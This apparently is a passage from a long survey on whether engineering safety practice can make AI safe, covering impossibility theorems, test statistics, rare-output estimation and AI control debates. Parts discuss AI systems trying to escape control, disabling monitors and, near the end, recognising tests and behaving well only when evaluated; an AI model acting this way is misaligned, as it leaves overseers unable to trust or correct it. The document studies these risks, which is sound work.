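Engineers usually defend a safeguard by showing that it makes accidents rarer. This defence is harder to make for AI if, as Cappelen and colleagues argue, AI becomes more powerful during the longer wait for the next accident. They don't extend the argument to aviation, since maintenance checklists don't obviously make aircraft more dangerous over time. Even if checklists did encourage manufacturers to build larger aircraft, most people would think mass air travel was worth the occasional worse crash, though they would worry more about a vehicle that could carry millions.

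A defender of the reply will probably attack the first premise. Cappelen and colleagues say this requires more than good safeguards, because safety has to improve faster than the danger grows, and they see three obstacles.

They call the first obstacle *bottlenecking*. Every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a programmer, a regulator or a switch that cuts the power, and each of these can be only so reliable. That is true, but a system can be more reliable than its parts. In the imaginary airliner, pumps that each failed once in 10,000 hours formed part of a system that failed about once in 10 billion. The obstacle is serious if every safeguard depends on the same person or switch, or if one cause can disable them all.

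The *perfection barrier* is the idea that each further step towards perfect safety is harder than the last. If a bullseye covers a tenth of a dartboard, hitting it can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board, and hitting the innermost tenth of the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard again. Causing damage takes no such precision, because a powerful system acting at random will do plenty of it. The contrast is plausible, but Cappelen and colleagues offer no measurements of how the difficulty rises as safety improves. The obstacle is greatest if the possible damage has no upper limit, because safety then has to come arbitrarily close to perfect.

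*Equilibrium fluctuation* is their answer to people who hope that more powerful AI will also produce better safeguards. Even if the capacities for safety and harm grow at the same rate, harm will sometimes get ahead by chance. They compare this to Superman and his enemy Lex Luthor both growing stronger. Superman may be ahead most of the time, but Luthor needs to get ahead only once, and the later he does, the more damage he can do.

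Whether that day ever comes depends on the size of the lead. A gambler who bets £1 at a time on a fair coin will eventually go broke, however much she starts with. If she wins six bets in ten and starts with £10, her chance of going broke is less than 2%, even if she never stops playing. A lasting advantage for safety could work the same way, unless the swings grew as the systems became more powerful, which is roughly what Cappelen and colleagues expect.

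Their discussion of other replies is more mixed. One reply is that a serious first failure would teach people more than a minor one. They respond that if chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb. But this assumes that the climber learns nothing from earlier climbs, which someone who hopes to learn from failure would deny.

Cappelen and colleagues deal more carefully with the objection that later failures matter too. In one example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack much bigger, but one should obviously save it. They accept this, but say that safeguards could still be harmful if they attracted money to AI and brought the final disaster forward. They call the overall effect complicated.

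Cappelen and colleagues concede that the second premise could fail. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber go higher, but she could also grab them as she fell, so a higher fall might do her less harm. A reactor's containment building limits the harm from an accident in a similar way. They doubt that anything comparable would work against the worst AI disasters, because some effects, above all deaths, can't be undone.

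The argument assumes that AI systems will keep becoming more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues mention that people might choose not to build extremely powerful systems, but leave that possibility for further work. Their argument is therefore much stronger against using safeguards to justify further increases in a system's power than against using them on a system whose power people have agreed to limit, where they might make sense.

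### Good enough, on certain conditions

Other critics think the engineering reply could succeed under the right conditions. Buck Shlegeris works on AI control, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm even if they try to get round their safeguards. In *Buck's Shortform*, a thread of notes he began in 2019, he doubts that AI developers should take safety cases as their model or safety engineering as their main inspiration, because the risks that worry him come from adversaries, either the AI systems themselves or the people using them. Researchers have tried to adapt safety cases to adversaries, but he considers this work experimental.

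Adam Scholl, replying to the note, agreed that nobody knows how to prevent AI systems from becoming adversaries, and that strong safety cases will be hard to make until somebody does. But he called this "a skill issue, not an inherent property of the domain", and said alignment research has traditionally aimed to acquire the skill. He thought there might not be enough time to become as confident about powerful AI as people are about a single airliner, and he found that prospect horrifying.

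Shlegeris had assumed that developers must treat their systems as adversaries, but he conceded that in theory a safety case might not require this. He also agreed that the situation was horrifying and inconsistent with the caution people apply to aircraft. He and Scholl agree about the present and differ mainly in emphasis. Scholl's view allows that the engineering reply might work in the future, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to release a powerful system now.

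Elsewhere in the thread, Shlegeris suggests what a developer with a good safety case might aim for. The chance that its AI systems escape in their first year of use should be below 1%, and below 5% if they try hard to escape. Suppose that a system which tries has exactly a 5% chance, and one which doesn't try never escapes. To keep the overall chance to 1%, the developer would have to show that the chance of the system trying is no more than one in five:

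1/5 × 5/100 = 1/100

A developer can therefore lower the risk either by making the system less likely to try or by making an attempt less likely to succeed. Scholl wants researchers to learn how to do the first, and Shlegeris's field concentrates on the second. He suspects competition will keep companies from reaching even this standard.

Another participant in the discussion thought that if AI systems were very powerful but not arbitrarily powerful, developers could probably make a safety case that got the risk down to around 1–5%, even if nobody understood how the systems worked. Control would supply part of the evidence. The rest could come from many experiments on models with deliberately induced faults, tools that detect plotting while a system runs, and methods for getting honest answers out of it. Some systems might also do most of their reasoning in written text, which people can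 inspect.

This participant called a risk of 1–5% horrifying and said it required vastly more investment, though it might be worth accepting if, for example, a war were about to break out. The figure is a judgement, not a calculation, and has no stated period. Even 1% is a hundred times the annual chance of core damage that the NRC accepts for a reactor. Anyone who cites the estimate to support the engineering reply should admit how far it is from ordinary engineering practice.

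A limit on capability also has to last. One commenter imagined a company that has its current model under control while a less cautious rival is two months behind. If the company couldn't learn how to make a more powerful successor safe within those two months, it would have to build one anyway. Shlegeris, who thinks control can deal with most of the risk of roughly human-level systems directly causing a catastrophe, said he shared this concern.

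The commenter William_S doubted that a safety case for AI could be as reliable as the physics behind the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion. Physicists had calculated that the explosion was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, and he thought most of the remaining risk was that they had made a mistake. He argued that when the evidence is weaker, companies will also weigh the benefits of releasing a system. Shlegeris agreed that companies would probably go ahead with a chance of disaster above 5%. He could even imagine agreeing with them, for example if another country were a month away from finishing a robot army. William_S replied that he would first want several sources to confirm that the army was real, and diplomacy and sabotage to have failed.

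Seth Herd, another commenter, proposed demanding safety cases now, while they are easy to make. Developers would be used to the requirement by the time they wanted to release an AGI, and couldn't meet it without real progress in alignment. Used this way, the engineering reply would stop advanced AI until somebody could show it was safe enough. Shlegeris thought companies and countries were too poorly coordinated to wait that long.

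### The three positions

The two critical positions differ from the engineering reply, and from each other, on the six questions that follow.

| Question | Engineering reply | Outright rejection | Conditional view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the theorems rule out probabilistic safety? | No, they concern the worst case. | No, but probabilistic safety is too little where extinction is at stake. | No, the difficulty is getting evidence about real systems. |
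| Can anyone show that catastrophe is very improbable? | Yes, with careful design, analysis and testing. | Not for a superintelligence, which might escape during the tests. | Not yet for powerful systems; 1–5% may be attainable for some. |
| Do layers of protection fail independently? | Often enough, if designers look for common causes. | Not reliably, since all of them depend on fallible people and devices. | Only if they still work when the system tries to defeat them. |
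| Can operators keep a general system within tested conditions? | Yes, with stated limits and monitoring. | No, so people should build only narrow tools. | Perhaps, while its capability stays limited. |
| Does the comparison survive a system that searches for weak points? | Yes, if developers plan for attacks as well as accidents. | No, because the system will eventually find one. | Only if people can prevent the search or withstand it. |
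| What risk is tolerable? | A very small one, above zero. | None, for superintelligence. | Ideally far less than 1–5%, though an emergency might justify more. |

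## Whether the impossibility theorems rule out probabilistic safety

Yampolskiy and most of his critics agree that the impossibility theorems leave room for probabilistic safety. Some recent papers go further and apply similar mathematics to systems that may make an occasional mistake. One of them concludes that no AI could ever count as a safety-critical system. If that were right, the engineering reply would fail regardless of any probability estimates.

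### From the halting problem to safety

Many of these results go back to Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell whether any given program will eventually stop. Suppose someone had written a checker that was always right. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, running for ever if the prediction is that it will stop, and stopping if the prediction is that it will run for ever. The checker would be wrong about this program, which contradicts the assumption that it was always right.

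A programmer can turn the question of whether a program stops into a question of whether it is safe by writing a program that tries to solve a puzzle and opens a vault only if it succeeds. The program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, a preprint by Tomás Pérez-Acle of San Sebastián University in Chile, gives an example that uses Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. The program checks each even number in turn and opens the vault if it finds an exception. Mathematicians have tested the conjecture up to four billion billion without finding one, but nobody has proved it, so nobody knows whether the program is safe.

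A program's safety can depend on whether some other program ever stops, so a checker that correctly classified every program as safe or unsafe would solve the halting problem.

Some programs can still be checked. If a program contains no instruction for opening the safe, anyone who reads the code can see that the safe will stay shut. The theorem guarantees that any checker will fail on some programs, but it doesn't establish how common those programs are, so a good checker may still fail only rarely.

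### What a checker can still do

Pérez-Acle considers three rules a developer might impose on programs written by an AI assistant. He requires every verdict to rest on finite evidence that a machine can check, and works out which verdicts such evidence can always support.

| Rule | Can evidence prove every violation? | Can evidence prove compliance in every case? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes. Run the program until it opens the safe. | No. It might open the safe at the next step. |
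| Never let the published output depend on a secret | No. If one output is shorter than the other, the program may just be slow. | No. Outputs that match so far may differ later. |
| Answer every request eventually | No. A late answer may still come. | No. The next request may go unanswered. |

Something similar is true of bridges. A bridge that collapses was unsafe, but one that has stood for 50 years may still fall.

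A time limit removes the difficulty in principle. If a program may run for only an hour, the checker can run it for an hour in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where it can do no harm, to see what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case because, as in Turing's proof, a program can be written to do the opposite of what the checker predicts. He demonstrated this with eight checkers and eight time limits, from 8 to 1,024 steps, generating a program to defy each checker. The checker that used the whole time limit was right every time, while the other seven, including one that stopped halfway and one that flipped a coin, were wrong every time.

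Real computers have finite memories, so someone could in principle check any program that runs on one, but the check can take too long to be practical. A memory of 300 bits, enough for about 40 letters of text, has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. For some programs of roughly that size, an always-correct checker would need a comparable number of steps.

A checker can avoid these problems if it doesn't have to judge every program. It needs only a list that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. The Linux operating system uses a checker of this kind for small programs that run in its core. The checker admits only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones.

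Caution of this kind can mean rejecting many safe systems. Pérez-Acle examined every possible machine of a certain type with three, four and five internal states. A crude rule that admitted only machines with no forbidden action anywhere accepted 71.9% of the safe three-state machines but only 47.3% of the safe five-state ones. A cleverer rule would probably accept more of them.

The guarantee is real for the programs on such a list, but it covers only the rule the developer wrote down. "Never open the safe" forbids one specific action, and nobody has written an equally precise rule against causing a catastrophe.

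### How often ordinary programs cause trouble

To find out how common the troublesome programs are, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of 11 lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. He ran each program for a fixed number of steps and passed it if it had not performed the forbidden action by then.

About 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, a 16-step test missed 2.9%, and a 32-step test missed 0.2%, or about six programs out of the 200,000 of that length. In the whole collection, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical".

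Even with long runs, the test for leaked secrets wrongly rejected up to 0.37% of the programs that kept the secret. These programs published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so their outputs differed when the test stopped, however long it ran. This error doesn't cause the test to accept programs that leak.

The results are encouraging for the engineering reply, but they have limits. Pérez-Acle left out programs whose true behaviour he couldn't establish, and these may well include the hardest to check. He also says his simulations don't estimate how deployed AI agents behave, since agents don't write code by picking instructions at random. The Goldbach program, which a person wrote deliberately, passed every test up to a million steps.

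The theorems do rule out one kind of probabilistic checking, a checker with at most a 1% chance of being wrong about any given program, even a program written to fool it. Pérez-Acle proves that if a checker flips coins and is right at least two-thirds of the time on every program, there is also a checker that flips no coins and is always right. The second checker works through the possible sequences of flips and returns the answer that accounts for more than half of them. Since Turing's result rules out a checker that is always right, it also rules out the coin-flipping one.

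The inspector could instead ask for a checker that is wrong about only 1% of the programs developers actually submit. The theorems set no limit on that error rate, and engineers use rates of this kind. A manufacturer's claim that a pump fails once in 10,000 hours, for example, covers pumps in normal use, not one chosen by a saboteur. The theorems therefore do not rule out probabilistic safety, but a low error rate on ordinary programs would mean little if an AI system searched for programs the checker gets wrong.

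### A tolerance too small to allow a mistake

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), also a preprint, claims that the impossibility extends to small error rates. The most relevant of its five "pillars of impossibility" is the claim that checking an AI system's safety is coNP-complete even with a non-zero tolerance for error.

A yes-or-no question belongs to the class coNP if a short piece of evidence can prove a "no" answer. "Is this system safe on every input?" qualifies, because a single harmful input proves that it isn't. No known method quickly answers every instance of a coNP-complete question, the hardest kind in the class, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

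Yao starts from a logical formula with *m* yes-or-no variables and constructs a system that behaves safely when the formula is true and unsafely when it is false. The system is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is true for every combination of values, and deciding whether a formula has that property is coNP-complete.

The proof then has to allow for some error, and Yao sets the tolerated error rate below one in 2^*m*. But there are only 2^*m* combinations of inputs, so even one bad combination exceeds that rate, and a system can meet it only by making no errors. With ten variables, for example, there are 1,024 combinations, and a single bad one gives an error rate of about 1 in 1,000. The theorem covers only tolerances stricter than that, so it restates the zero-error theorem.

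The hard range that the proof covers shrinks as systems become more complex. A requirement of one in a billion lies inside it only for systems with 29 variables or fewer. Such a system has at most about 540 million combinations, and a computer that tried a million a second could try them all in nine minutes. Yao is therefore wrong to say that the requirement falls within the hard range for any sufficiently complex system.

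A better proof could show that it is hard to decide exactly whether an error rate is above or below one in a billion, since a single bad input might make the difference. Engineers rarely need to settle cases that close. They can test random inputs to distinguish a rate well below the limit from one well above it, with a small chance of being wrong. The number of tests they need depends on the limit, not on the number of possible inputs, although a very low limit requires an enormous number of tests.

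Yao also offers a general theorem that impossibility results for zero error carry over to every larger tolerance under certain conditions. The proof assumes that the systems that meet a loose tolerance are a subset of those that meet a strict one, when the reverse is true. Everyone who scores at least 90% in an exam also scores at least 80%, but some people may score at least 80% even if nobody scores 100%.

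However, in an experiment in the same paper, Yao sampled 50,000 simple systems at random and found that 186 of them (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. If the general theorem applied to these systems, the proportion would be zero. Yao presents the figure as evidence that safe systems are extremely rare, and among random systems they are. But developers train their systems instead of choosing them at random, and they can use training to search for a rare safe one.

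### Whether any AI can be safety-critical

Yao concludes that a safety-critical AI system is "a logical impossibility". Engineers call a system safety-critical because of the harm its failure could do, whether or not anyone has shown that it is safe, so an AI that controls a car's brakes qualifies. Yao seems to mean that no AI could pass the safety analysis that engineers require of such systems.

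Yao argues, without relying on coNP, that developers cannot begin a safety analysis of a machine learning system. Yao says that safety engineers have to list every way a system can fail. Developers use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for a task, and Yao infers that they cannot list all the ways of breaking those rules either.

Yao's argument has some merit for general-purpose models, as Touzet and colleagues also found. But Yao overstates what engineers do. Engineers list the accidents they consider credible and add safety margins for conditions they haven't foreseen. The inference also fails for many narrow systems. Nobody can write down complete rules for recognising a handwritten 7, but a bank can list the ten digits its cheque reader might return and work out what happens when each is wrong.

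Worst-case hardness doesn't show that AI cannot be made safe. Yao's construction works for any software that can evaluate a logical formula, including ordinary flight-control code. If worst-case hardness were enough to disqualify a system, engineers couldn't certify any complex software. But as Yao acknowledges, they have used formal verification successfully on hardware and software for decades, partly by designing systems that are easy to check. AI models are much harder to check than flight-control code, but this difference comes from how developers make them and doesn't follow from the theorem.

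Yao is more persuasive about units. If an AI system makes 1,000 decisions a second and one in a billion is catastrophic, it will cause a catastrophe about every 11.6 days. The NRC's figure for damage to a reactor's core is one in 10,000 years. To match that, the system could make no more than about one catastrophic decision in 300 trillion. A developer who borrows aviation's one in a billion without saying "per flight hour" has therefore promised very little. The lower rate might be unachievable in practice, but no theorem in the paper shows that it is impossible.

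Yao anticipates the objection that the argument concerns only the worst case, and replies that a capable system with the wrong aims will seek out the worst case. That may be true, but it is a prediction about how AI systems will behave, and coNP-completeness does not support it. Yao also lists three ways forward. One is to build capable systems and rely on testing and monitoring, with safety claims that are statistical instead of proven. Yao calls this accepting "blind risk". Defenders of the engineering reply would dispute the word "blind", but this is recognisably the approach they favour.

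### What agreement costs

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a sounder treatment of tolerances. Unlike the preprints by Pérez-Acle and Yao, it has been peer reviewed, and it appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence in March 2026.

Nayebi models alignment as a conversation in which a group of *N* people and AI systems exchange messages about *M* objectives, such as honesty or privacy. They stop when, for each objective, any two participants' estimates of how good the outcome will be are within a tolerance ε of each other. If ε is 0.1, for example, estimates of 0.72 and 0.80 count as agreement. The group must reach this agreement with probability at least 1 − δ.

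In the hardest cases, the participants have to exchange at least on the order of this many bits of information:

*M* × *N*² × log(1/ε)

No amount of computing power removes this limit. Tightening the tolerance from 1/10 to 1/1,000 only triples the bound, whereas doubling the number of participants quadruples it. If eight billion people took part, *N*² would be 64 billion billion for each objective. Nayebi concludes that nobody can encode "all human values" and that people should agree on a short list. This is a serious obstacle to an ambitious version of alignment, but it doesn't rule out a system that meets a few agreed requirements with a small error.

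Nayebi also gives a procedure that always reaches agreement. The number of messages it needs grows in proportion to the number of situations a task can involve, which is about a billion for a task described by 30 yes-or-no facts. An earlier version of the work, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), notes that the number of messages does not grow this way if the participants start with the same beliefs, though Nayebi considers that unrealistic even for two humans.

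The procedure also needs far more resources when δ is very small. One part of the requirement grows as 1/δ², so cutting the chance of failure from one in 100 to one in a billion multiplies that part by 100 trillion. Another procedure might need less, because the lower bound doesn't depend on δ.

Neither ε nor δ is an accident rate, because people and machines can agree closely about a plan and all be wrong about it. The model also assumes that the participants reason well and report their estimates honestly, and Nayebi points out that real conditions can only be harder. His result that comes closest to addressing accidents is about training. When there are many possible situations and few samples, the samples will miss some rare and harmful situations. He therefore gives overseers advice that safety engineers would find familiar, which is to concentrate on safety-critical situations instead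 of spreading their effort evenly.

### Systems that change themselves

A safety certificate may no longer hold once the system rewrites itself. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a preprint by Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita of Jaume I University in Spain, proves that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a safe system will still be safe after its next change. Having a second AI supervise the first leads to a regress like the one Yampolskiy described, in which each checker needs another checker.

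Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, and he equates these with narrow AI. That equation is doubtful, because a model that can write code, translate and plan a holiday doesn't become narrow when its developer freezes it. He also accepts that someone can check one fixed, finite system at one moment, although this may take an impractical amount of computing. A developer could therefore forbid unchecked changes and treat every new version as a new product, as an aircraft manufacturer does after redesigning a wing.

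He argues that practical, limited checks also fail. For every such check that never rejects correct evidence, some sequence of changes passes at each stage while the system remains unsafe. This again shows that a bad sequence exists, but not how likely a system is to follow it.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) adds error rates to the problem. A gate accepts or rejects each change that a system proposes to itself. Over an unlimited series of proposals, its chances of accepting a dangerous change must add up to a finite total, and its chances of accepting a good change must add up to infinity, so that the system never stops improving. The paper proves that meeting both requirements is impossible under some conditions and possible under others.

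The first condition is demanding. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 dangerous changes, and the gate has a 1% chance of accepting each one. The chance that it stops them all is about 1 in 23,000. If the gate's error rate started at 1% and halved with every proposal, the chance of ever accepting a dangerous change would be at most 2%, however long the series went on:

1/100 + 1/200 + 1/400 + … = 2/100

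A constant risk of one in a billion per hour adds up without limit for aircraft too. People accept it because they retire aircraft and society can survive the loss of one. Keeping a superintelligence safe for ever requires a risk that keeps falling, but someone who plans for only 1,000 changes could manage with a constant one-in-a-million chance of failure per change, which adds up to no more than one in 1,000.

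Developers could build only systems that they know how to check, instead of inspecting arbitrary ones. In 2025, Melo and colleagues proposed building AI from components already proven safe. As Gumbau Mezquita describes the proposal, the designs would be finite and would always stop, so they could in principle be checked exhaustively. Pérez-Acle found that this works for small machines, sorting all 2,744 of his three-state machines into safe and unsafe without error. Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking one finite machine doesn't cover whatever the machine turns itself into. That objection is much weaker if the rules of construction also govern every later change.

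A system built from safe parts can still be unsafe. Bleach and ammonia, for example, are each safe enough to keep under the sink, but mixing them produces a toxic gas. A safety proof about components therefore has to cover how they combine. Today's large models also have few separate components to analyze.

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026), another preprint, describes an attempt to do this for the software around a model. Its developers defined a simplified version of their system and had a computer check every state to confirm that nothing could bypass the safety controls. They also compared the simplified version with records of the real system, and broke it deliberately to test whether the checker would detect the faults, which it did. The central guarantee held through six further releases, and the rules for self-improvement allowed the system to tighten its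 own restrictions but never loosen them.

This shows that a developer can prove something useful about a system that changes itself, despite the theorems. The proof shows only that no action bypasses the controls. The controls could still approve a harmful action because they fail to recognise it as harmful.

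## Whether very small failure probabilities can be shown for AI

The theorems don't prevent developers from measuring how often an AI system fails in ordinary use. But for the engineering reply to succeed, developers must show, with evidence an outsider could check, that catastrophic failures are rare enough to be tolerable. The obvious way to do this is to run the system many times and count the failures.

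### How much testing a small number takes

Suppose a system runs *n* times without failing. If its true chance of failure on each run is *p*, and the runs don't affect each other, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians commonly set this chance at 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

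*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if a kettle has boiled 300 times without blowing a fuse, its owner can be 95% confident that it blows one no more than once in 100 boils. A kettle that blew fuses more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of boiling 300 times without blowing one.

Aviation's limit for a single catastrophic failure condition is one per billion flight hours. To show by testing alone that a system meets this limit, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of running one copy of the system.

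AI developers can run many copies of a system at once, and a million copies would accumulate three billion hours of operation in about four months. People already send language models billions of queries a day. If every query counts as a trial, a few days without a failure would support a claim that the failure rate is no more than one in a billion queries.

But at that scale even one failure in a billion queries is frequent, as Yao showed by comparing units, and adding copies increases the rate of failures as much as it speeds up the test. Suppose a developer wants to show that all its copies together cause a catastrophe no more than once in 10,000 years, the frequency of core damage that the NRC accepts for one reactor. By the rule of three, it would need 30,000 years of full-scale use without a catastrophe. It could shorten this only by testing the system at a larger scale than people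 use it.

### What engineers concluded about software

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a similar case, with a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. They calculated that engineers testing one copy of the system should expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait to 114 years, but budgets for such systems rarely allowed more than ten copies.

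Butler and Finelli also asked whether engineers could save time by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug fix and on less than 0.1% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Some systems are easier to test because they receive inputs slowly. Butler and Finelli put the expected testing time at 1.3 years for a program that receives one input a day, if engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second. But flight-control software receives about ten inputs a second, and a popular chatbot receives far more.

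Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone should believe after seeing a program run without failure. If she knows nothing else about it and has watched it for *t*₀ hours, they calculate the chance that it will last another *t* hours as:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about one chance in 1,000 of lasting another million. An engineer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure to show that it had an even chance of lasting a billion more. Prior knowledge of the design would help, but in one example, an engineer who could test for only 1,000 hours had to start out almost believing the million-hour claim she wanted to establish.

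Repairs make very small failure probabilities harder to show, because a repair can introduce a more serious fault than the one it removes. Engineers then can't rely fully on the hours of failure-free operation recorded before the repair. AI developers have this problem whenever they retrain a model to correct a bad answer, since they change parameters that the model also uses for other tasks.

None of this sets a fixed limit on what testing can establish. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper and complained that people credited them with a limit of about one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, when they had only shown how much evidence each claim would need. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one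 meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

### Evidence from the design

Aviation largely avoids the problem by leaving software out of the calculation. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that the limit of one in a billion excluded software faults. Developers instead followed DO-178B, a standard that set rules for developing aviation software. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini recalled their unkind paraphrase of this position, in which regulators require a very low probability of failure, admit that nobody can prove it, and accept some other, insufficient method.

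Defenders of the approach say that regulators were right not to demand a demonstration that nobody can give. Some complex software has also proved extremely reliable in use. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone exchanges that reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in 1990.

But a good record in use can't justify the first release, because it only exists afterwards, and a good development process is weaker evidence than it seems. The US National Academies warn that even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software. If a process has succeeded all *n* times it was used, and there is no other evidence about it, Littlewood and Strigini estimate the chance that it will succeed again as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, that chance is 11 in 12.

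Littlewood and Strigini point out that when engineers follow good practice to avoid, remove and rule out bugs, they gain evidence that a program has no faults, rather than evidence that it fails at a particular low rate. Claiming that a program has no faults makes sense if it is short and several people have checked it line by line, but makes little sense for a language model, because language models make mistakes. A developer would have to make a narrower claim, for example that the model never tries to disable its monitor, and then find evidence for that.

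Engineers in other fields get such evidence from safety margins, well-understood theory, simple designs and small changes to designs they already trust. Little of this is available for a trained neural network:

- **Safety margins.** A bridge that can hold 40 tonnes can hold 20. Software has no equivalent rule, because it fails on particular combinations of inputs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that merely rewording a request could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.
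- **Theory.** In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), researchers including some at the Alignment Research Center predicted the average output of certain neural networks without running them on sample inputs. But these networks were untrained, and their numbers were still random.
- **Small changes.** A developer could alter a trusted model only slightly, but nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are, or of how much trust should carry over from one to the other.
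- **Code checks.** Aviation's rules require tests that exercise the decisions in a program's code. The code that runs a neural network is fairly short and does much the same arithmetic on every input, so a test can exercise all of it and reveal little about the model.

Proofs about the software around a model, like the one in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, are useful evidence about a system's design, but they don't cover the model's decisions. For now, AI developers can adopt aviation's rules for ordinary software, but those rules don't provide the same assurance about a trained model.

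### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

Researchers have tried to get more information out of each test than a pass or fail. A model may answer the same question differently each time, so one that refuses a dangerous request once might comply on one attempt in 5,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, estimate this probability for each query in a test set and look at the ten highest values. On a suitable logarithmic scale, the highest values rise in roughly a straight line as the number of queries grows, so the researchers extend the line to predict how likely the model is to comply with the riskiest query in a much larger set.

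Angell and colleagues estimate the chance of a harmful answer to a single query. They alter the model's internal signals to make harmful answers more common, then give each harmful answer they collect less weight the more the alteration raised its probability. A doctor could similarly study a rare disease by looking for patients in a hospital rather than door to door, as long as she corrected for how much likelier sick people are to be there.

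Their results also show that testing only one answer per request can greatly understate the risk. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that its developer had trained to refuse harmful requests, gave a harmful answer to only 1.6% of 313 such requests when the researchers took its most likely answer to each. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once.

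Both methods depend on a dangerous answer having some measurable probability. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center also tried to estimate the probability of a failure without finding any example of it. This is easy for a safe with a six-digit code, because a random guess has a one-in-a-million chance of opening it even if nobody can find the code. Wu and Hilton recorded a model's internal signals on ordinary inputs and extrapolated to the rare combinations that would produce a given output. They compared this with methods that search for inputs that trigger the output.

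| Work | Models | What the researchers estimated | Range they checked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Claude 3 and 3.5 models, and versions without safety training | The riskiest query in a large set, mostly for one particular harmful sentence | From 100–1,000 queries to 10,000–90,000 | Within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time |
| Angell and colleagues | Five fairly small models | The chance of a harmful answer to one query | Down to about 1 in 10,000 | Matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
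| Wu and Hilton | Tiny models with one, two or four layers | The chance that one particular word or word fragment comes next | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion | Better than plain sampling; searching beat extrapolating |

The forecasts by Jones and colleagues are impressive for so little data. Most were within a factor of ten, but some missed by so much that the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. The researchers believe the method could extend to billions of queries, but they have not tested it at that scale.

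Wu and Hilton estimated probabilities as low as aviation's failure probabilities, but only for single words in tiny models. Parulekar and Liu (2026) re-examined their methods in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They found that the searches often returned zero for the rarest outputs, while extrapolation tended to overestimate. They also objected that Wu and Hilton had adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know. Their own method was less biased than extrapolation, but its errors varied more between outputs.

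In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied related methods to 12 much larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They ran a batch of prompts, kept those that produced the worst behaviour, generated variations on them and repeated the process. If each of three stages kept the worst tenth, for example, the remaining prompts would represent about one in 1,000. With as few as 200 runs, they could estimate the probability of an extremely long answer. But their prompts were artificial strings of text, and they caution that the results don't estimate how often such answers occur in real use.

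Researchers need the true probability to check any of these estimates, and they usually find it by brute force. Wu and Hilton ran each tiny model about 4.3 billion times on each type of input, enough to see a one-in-a-billion output about four times. Checking estimates this way is infeasible for a large model carrying out long tasks, which is where developers most need them.

### Whether tests resemble real use

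Every calculation so far assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the inputs the system will receive in use. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and acknowledge that attackers may adapt their questions to a model's answers and that people may use the model in new settings.

An AI system may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Wu and Hilton describe a model that looks for clues about whether it is in training and behaves well only if it is. If such a model recognises a test, passing it provides no evidence about how the model will behave elsewhere.

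The rule of three shows how much this matters. If only a fraction *u* of the tests look like real use to the system, and it behaves well whenever it recognises a test, only that fraction counts:

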